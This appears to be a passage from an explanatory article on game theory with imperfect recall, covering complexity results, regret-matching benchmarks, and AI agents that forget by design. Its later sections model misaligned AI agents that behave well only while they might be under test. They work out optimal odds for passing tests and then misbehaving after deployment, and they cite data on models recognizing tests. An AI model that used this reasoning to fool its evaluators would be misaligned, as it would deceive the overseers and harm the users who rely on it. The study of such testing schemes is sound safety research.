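CDT equilibria, by contrast, exist in every such game, as Nicolas Lambert and colleagues proved in 2019. Nash equilibria are sure to exist in concave games, in which each player's payoff curve bends downwards in that player's own strategy. But *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking whether a game is concave is NP-hard in a class of polynomial games that includes imperfect-recall games. The paper also gives a series of increasingly powerful tests, each of which runs in polynomial time and which together eventually certify almost every concave game.

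### NP-hard does not mean exponential

An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. It still might not take exponential time, because many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. To conclude that a problem takes exponential time, researchers used to rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3SAT does.

OpenAI has refuted the hypothesis, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in October 2026 on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. According to Aaronson (2026), the new 3SAT algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps for n variables, which is less than exponential but far from polynomial. Even for a million variables, dividing by √log n shrinks the exponent by less than a factor of 4.

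The NP-hardness results for forgetful agents are unaffected, since they rest on P ≠ NP, but some finer results have lost their footing. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, rewrite games without absentmindedness in a form that standard solvers can handle. The size of the new form is at most proportional to

|H| · (b + 1)^(k+1),

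where |H| is the number of points in the tree, b is the largest number of actions at any of them, and k measures how much the player can forget. They called this bound essentially optimal because, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm could avoid the dependence on b. The method still works, but the argument that nobody can do much better needs a new basis.

### Tests on 61 problems

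Worst-case theorems leave open how hard typical problems are. For the 2026 paper on decision making under imperfect recall, Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems with between 86 and about 23 million points in their trees. The problems are of three types:

- Simulation problems, in which an agent cannot tell a test from real deployment.
- Detection problems, in which an agent searches a network for hidden groups, as in the game Battleship, but has to forget every miss. They model privacy rules, such as a duty to delete the records of unsuitable blood donors.
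- Random problems, with randomly drawn trees and payoffs.

The paper's main candidates are regret matching (RM) and a variant called RM+, both known from poker programs. The algorithm keeps a running score, called regret, for each action at each information set. In every round it computes the slopes u at the current strategy x and updates the regrets r by

r(a) ← r(a) + u(a) − Σ x(b) u(b),

where the sum runs over all actions b at that information set. An action gains regret if its slope is above the average for the current mix. The next strategy then plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. RM+ differs only in that it resets negative regrets to zero after each round.

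Suppose the driver uses RM+ and starts by continuing with probability 1/2. The slopes are 3 for continuing and 2 for exiting, so only continuing gains regret, and in the next round he always continues. Exiting then has the steeper slope, and the probability of continuing falls to 0.2. Over the next two rounds it rises to 0.656 and then 0.664, close to the optimal 2/3. RM+ doesn't need a step size, unlike gradient descent, which can be slow or unstable if the step size is badly chosen.

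The comparison included plain gradient descent, AMSGrad (a version that adapts its step sizes) and Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum if it finishes. The slope-based methods ran from 12 random starting points on each problem, and the paper reports the median. A run stopped when the KKT gap, which measures how far the strategy is from satisfying the KKT conditions, fell to one millionth, or after 6,000 rounds or four hours. The time limit was 12 hours for three very large detection problems. Gradient descent used the best of four step sizes for each problem and AMSGrad used the best of 27 settings, while RM and RM+ had nothing to tune.

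| | Gurobi | Gradient descent | AMSGrad | RM | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converged | 27.9% | 72.1% | 98.4% | 83.6% | 90.2% |
| Matched the best value found | 36.1% | 44.3% | 60.7% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Fastest to converge | 0% | 11.5% | 37.7% | 29.5% | 21.3% |
| Average rank for convergence, out of eight methods | 8.00 | 5.08 | 3.35 | 2.80 | 2.70 |

The paper's main claim is that regret matching methods "consistently outperform" common gradient-based optimizers, "often by orders of magnitude". They did outperform plain gradient descent, but the claim somewhat overstates the margin. Where both methods converged, RM+, a regret matching method, was usually less than ten times faster. The differences were larger on problems where gradient descent did not converge. On a detection problem with 3.8 million points, gradient descent stopped with a remaining gap of 0.003, compared with 0.00005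 for RM+.

The claim does not hold as stated against AMSGrad, which converged on more problems than any other method and was most often the fastest. However, the reported times favor AMSGrad because they leave out the time spent trying 27 settings. AMSGrad also tended to reach lower values on the detection problems. On one with 2.2 million points, it converged in 23 minutes to a value of 15.87, whereas RM+ took more than three hours and reached 16.36. AMSGrad often found the better value on the large random problems, and all the slope-based methods reached the same values on the simulation problems. RM+ is therefore a good default for someone who does not want to tune anything, but a user who has time for tuning has reason to try AMSGrad too.

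Gurobi finished only on small problems, with up to about 100,000 points for simulation problems and 20,000 for the other types. But it can find better strategies than the faster methods. On a random problem with about 12,000 points, it took almost two hours to find a strategy worth 1.00, while RM+ stopped at 0.93 in under a second.

Tewolde and colleagues also construct cases in which the methods fail badly. If the payoff is 16x²(1 − x)², the best choice is x = 1/2. From almost any other starting point, regret matching jumps to 0 or 1, where the payoff and its slope are both zero, so it stays there. Gradient descent finds the optimum if it starts close enough. They give a second payoff curve on which regret matching succeeds but gradient descent can get stuck, and a third on which both usually fail.

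### Why RM+ converges

When the group ran these experiments, nobody had proved that regret matching converges on problems of this kind. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) proved this for RM+ in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*. RM+ reaches a KKT gap of ε within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴, so it finds approximate CDT equilibria. The proof was difficult because RM+ can overshoot, as it does in the driver's second round. But the regrets grow as long as the gap is large, and larger regrets make each later change of strategy smaller. Eventually the changes are small enough that every round improves the payoff.

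For problems with several information sets, the rate of 1/ε⁴ requires suitably chosen starting regrets. If the regrets start at zero, as they usually do, the proof guarantees only 1/ε⁸. At the benchmark's target of one millionth, these rates mean 10²⁴ and 10⁴⁸ rounds, ignoring constants, yet RM+ converged within 6,000 rounds on nine in ten problems. The theorem shows that RM+ cannot cycle forever, but it does not explain why RM+ is so fast in practice or give any reason to expect it to find better equilibria than competing algorithms.

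Plain RM has no such guarantee. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a two-player game with shared payoffs in which RM takes exponentially many rounds to get near an equilibrium. The result applies to forgetful agents too, because two such players are equivalent to one agent that chooses twice and forgets its first choice. RM is slow in this game because it lets the regret of a bad action fall far below zero. If that action later becomes the only good one, RM cannot use it until its regret is above zero again, and the wait grows longer each time. RM+ avoids the wait by resetting negative regrets to zero.

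## AI agents that are copied, reset or tested in simulation

Tewolde and colleagues argue that forgetting is easier to model in AI agents than in humans, because designers decide what a program stores. It is hard to predict what a person will forget, or when, so even models of human behaviour usually assume perfect recall. The group's papers describe several kinds of system that would forget by design.

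### Why software forgets

Unlike an agent that merely lacks information, a forgetful agent can't keep what it learns and use it later. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of an AI driving assistant that takes over when the human driver makes a serious mistake, such as falling asleep. The assistant keeps no record of these events, perhaps to spare the owner higher insurance rates. Suppose half of all drivers are good and have one such emergency while they own the car, and the other half are bad and have two. When the assistant takes over, how likely is it that the driver is good? The answer may affect when it hands back control.

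This is the Sleeping Beauty problem with a bad driver in place of Tails, so halfers answer 1/2 and thirders 1/3. An assistant with a memory would also start at 1/2, but at the second emergency it would know that the driver is bad. The forgetful assistant keeps no record of the first emergency, so it cannot tell which of the two it is facing.

Forgetting can also protect trade secrets. An inventor who wants funding has to reveal the idea, and the investor may then use it without paying. Tewolde and colleagues mention a proposal to delegate the investor's decision to an AI agent with imperfect recall. The inventor cannot simply withhold the idea from the agent, because the agent needs it to make the decision.

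Suppose a company installs copies of a recommendation system on many phones to learn which content works. The copies act independently for a day before they report back. If they follow a fixed rule, every user sees the same content and the company learns little, so each copy should randomize separately. A program with perfect recall would not need to randomize, but no copy has a record of what the others have shown.

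Game theorists also treat a team whose members cannot communicate as one forgetful player, much as Isbell did with organisations. When the second member acts, this player has forgotten what the first member saw or did. No single member's ignorance would explain why the team struggles to coordinate. The same model fits a program spread over several computers, if one computer has to act before it receives a message from another.

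Forgetting can also save computation. Poker has too many situations for a program to analyse each one separately, so programmers simplify the game by making the program forget less important details of earlier rounds. According to Tewolde and colleagues, such simplified games were a key component of the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em.

### The value of recall

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much agents lose by forgetting. For a single agent, they divide the best payoff it could get with perfect recall by the best it can get without it. Perfect recall restores only what the agent once knew. The absentminded driver could get 4 with perfect recall and gets 4/3 without it, so his value of recall is 3.

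The ratio between what an agent can expect to earn with memory and without it has no upper limit. In one example, an agent called Lenny has to choose left n/2 times and then right n/2 times, and his memory is reset after every choice. He gets 1 for the exact sequence and 0 for anything else. He would always succeed if he could remember his earlier choices, but without memory his best strategy is to toss a fair coin each time, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for ten choices.

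A lone agent that plays optimally can lose from forgetting only if it is absentminded or the game involves chance. Otherwise it can fix the best sequence of actions in advance and follow it without remembering anything. Berker and colleagues derive an upper bound on the loss in each case and show that the bounds multiply if both conditions hold. For example, the driver can get home with probability 1/4 by tossing a fair coin at each exit, so memory can improve his payoff by a factor of at most 4.

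Calculating the value of recall is NP-hard. So is choosing which memories to restore when a designer can restore only some of them.

Memory can hurt an agent that needs other people's trust, although a lone agent can always ignore a memory it does not need. Berker and colleagues describe Alice, who is considering an investment bot called Bobble that starts with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice gets a small compensation and leaves. If it cheats afterwards, it can steal her money. If Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over, it has reason to be honest throughout, so Alice can trust it. With perfect recall, it would behave during the trial and steal later. Alice would foresee this and refuse to deal with it, which would leave both worse off.

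### Tests that look like the real task

Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a trading strategy that benefits its user but harms the market, and that is hard to detect in live trading. A regulator could run copies of trading agents in a simulated exchange, where the strategy is easy to spot, and fine offenders real money. If an agent cannot tell the two exchanges apart, the strategy may no longer be worth the risk. This deterrent can fail if the agent recognizes the simulation, much as software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and behaved differently on the road.

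If an agent knows that there will be three tests and remembers all three, it knows that the next round is real, even if the tester doesn't reveal this. The tester therefore has to erase the agent's memory after each test or use fresh copies.

In the testing model of Tewolde and colleagues, the tester deploys an agent only if it acts well in every simulated round. If it acts badly in a test, it gets 0 and the process ends. Once deployed, it gets 10 for the unwanted act and 1 for the wanted one. Suppose there are exactly n tests, and let g be the probability that the agent acts well. It has to use the same g in every round, so its expected payoff is

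gⁿ · (10(1 − g) + g) = gⁿ(10 − 9g).

The slope is zero at g = 10n / (9(n + 1)), so the best g is 5/9 for one test, 20/27 for two and 1 for nine. With more than nine tests, it stays at 1. The table shows the consequences for the tester.

| Tests | Best g for the agent | Chance of passing every test | Chance of a bad act once deployed | Chance of passing and then acting badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
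| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 5/9 | 56% | 44% | 25% |
| 2 | 20/27 | 55% | 26% | 14% |
| 4 | 8/9 | 62% | 11% | 7% |
| 8 | 80/81 | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| 9 or more | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, distinguish two ways such tests help. A misaligned agent, one that prefers the unwanted act, sometimes reveals itself in a test (the screening effect). It also behaves better after deployment because, for all it knows, it might still be in a test (the disciplining effect). With these payoffs, screening works best with two tests, which catch 45% of misaligned agents. More tests catch fewer of them but make the rest behave better, so the overall risk keeps falling.

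Nine tests are enough because an agent reasoning causally partway through gains nothing on average by misbehaving. If it always acts well, it goes through ten rounds that look alike, nine tests and the real one, so a thirder assigns a probability of 1/10 to the current round being real. Misbehaving just once would get it 10 with that probability, or 1 on average, the same as for behaving. With eight tests the average would be 10/9, so it would be tempted to misbehave.

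A tester who sees an agent pass nine tests learns nothing about whether it is aligned, since aligned and misaligned agents both pass every time. The misaligned agent behaves well only while it believes it may be in a test.

Leaving the number of tests to chance can weaken the incentive. In an example by Tewolde and colleagues, the tester runs at most two tests, each with probability 4/5, and otherwise moves straight to deployment. The agent's best g is then about 0.55, compared with 0.74 when both tests are certain to happen. The benchmark also includes problems with several kinds of test, such as city and motorway driving for an autonomous car, where an agent may behave well in one setting to get the chance to misbehave in another.

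### When the agent would rather not be deployed

In their main model, Chen and colleagues assume a more severe conflict, in which the misaligned agent would rather not be deployed than have to act well. Suppose it gets −1 instead of 1 for the wanted act. Its expected payoff is then gⁿ(10 − 11g), and its best g is 10n / (11(n + 1)), which is always below 10/11. Its probability of passing is therefore only 16% for nine tests and 0.3% for fifty, so screening becomes almost perfect with enough tests.

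The tester may prefer deploying a misaligned agent to rejecting it if good work is valuable enough. It can promise to deploy any agent whose share of good acts in the tests meets a threshold slightly below 10/11. If there are many tests, the misaligned agent does best by acting well just often enough to pass, and it acts well equally often once deployed. This works only if the promise is binding. Otherwise, once the tester expects the agent to be worth deploying, it would want to deploy it whatever the results, and an agent that foresees this has no reason to act well. The tester can still screen agents without a binding promise, but on average it does no better than if it could identify misaligned agents and reject them all.

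A tester could also leave the agent's memory intact and keep the number of tests random and secret. Chen and colleagues show that this works if the tester can commit to a testing plan in advance, but fails in their main model if it can't. If there is a known maximum number of tests, a misaligned agent that has passed them all knows that the next round is real and acts badly, so a tester with serious doubts about the agent would refuse to deploy it then. That makes the previous round the last one in which deployment is possible, and the same reasoning applies there. Erasing the agent's memory prevents this because the agent can no longer count rounds.

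Screening can work even if the disguise is imperfect. If every clue the agent might see in deployment also appears in tests with some minimum probability, enough tests will still expose a misaligned agent. More reliable clues require more tests. Disciplining is more fragile. If the agent has a 10% chance of recognizing deployment with certainty, it will act badly at least 10% of the time once deployed, even with the milder payoffs of 10 and 1.

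Current models can often recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each commercial developer did best. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models act on this recognition, but the scores make perfect discipline after nine tests an unrealistic target.

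The scheme also requires a task that the tester can simulate convincingly and whose results it can check. Chen and colleagues give the proof of a mathematical conjecture as an example of a result that is easy to check. Long-term planning tasks are harder to simulate and to check, and they may be among the most valuable to delegate.

### Agents that simulate each other

The simulator may also be another player. In the trust game, player 1 can give player 2 $10, which triples to $30, and player 2 can then return any part of it. A selfish player 2 would return nothing, so player 1 gives nothing. If player 1 can first simulate player 2, however, then a player 2 that finds itself with $30 may be in the simulation, where a generous choice would lead player 1 to hand over real money. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that player 2's decision then depends on how likely it thinks it is that it is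 being simulated, which depends on how often player 1 simulates.

Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer extend this idea in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*. Two agents watch a simulation of their own situation together before they act. The simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so on. Each simulation has a small chance of failing, so the nesting eventually stops. The paper proves that this set-up is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly.

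Repetition can make cooperation rational. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until one defects, and then defect forever. With the payoffs given earlier, a defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so neither player benefits from defecting first if the chance of another round is always at least 1/3. However, always defecting is also an equilibrium, so joint simulation makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

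### Newcomb's problem and causal reasons to take one box

A predictor may also work by simulating the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent is offered a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. The predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and nothing otherwise. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because agents who do so can expect to find the million. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the box.

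Cooper and colleagues study what happens if the agent thinks it may be the predictor's simulation. In the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put in the million. In reality, it costs the agent $1,000. If both cases are equally likely, one box is better by

0.5 · 1,000,000 − 0.5 · 1,000 = $499,500

on average. A credence of one in a thousand in being the simulation is already enough, provided that the simulated agent cares about what the real one receives.

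The argument also works for a less reliable predictor. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin, simulates the agent on Tails and fills the box at random on Heads. The agent then chooses once on Heads and twice on Tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder assigns a credence of 1/3 to being in the simulation, and taking one box is still better by about $332,667.

Only some such problems can be recast in terms of simulations. Cooper and colleagues describe the predictor, or anything else that depends on the agent's strategy, by a function from the agent's action probabilities to the predictor's. If this function can be reproduced by sampling the agent's action a fixed number of times and responding to the results, the problem becomes an ordinary one with imperfect recall. The ex ante optimal strategy then passes the test for a CDT agent with thirder beliefs. Only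 certain polynomials can be reproduced this way, which rules out a square root, for example.

One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If she cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to do so at each decision with probability

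F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

If Theodora simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise, the two decisions would require six simulations, and Dorothea would give herself a 6/7 chance of being one of them. Her best strategy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which earns 2.19 on average and passes the CDT test. Never cooperating also passes and earns 2.08. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 passes too, although it earns 1.68 and is her worst strategy.

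Cooper and colleagues offer three ways to cover more cases:

- If the function is merely continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it ever more closely. Some strategies that pass the CDT test in these models converge to the ex ante optimal ones. However, an oddly chosen series can also lead to many other strategies.
- If the function is differentiable, a simulation model can match the effect of small changes around the agent's current strategy. The optimal strategy then passes the test exactly. But the agent has to believe that the number and use of the simulations depend on its own strategy, and the model may be wrong about larger changes.
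- "Generalised Generalised Thirding" does without explicit simulations. It gives more weight to parts of the world that respond strongly to small changes in the agent's strategy. It also requires a differentiable function and accepts the same strategies as the second method.

These results are most convincing if the predictor runs simulations. If it uses, say, a personality test instead, the agent has to assign a probability to "being" a prediction that may involve nothing like an agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does. Unless that idea has independent support, the agent's beliefs look as if they were chosen to fit the decision they are meant to justify.

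The function may jump, for instance if a predictor fills the box only when the probability of taking one box reaches a threshold. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with jumps, the only optimal strategy fails the CDT test under all reasonable self-locating beliefs. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and gives no credence to situations that cannot arise. They also show that the approach can fail if the random choices that a predictor or twin makes at different times are not independent.
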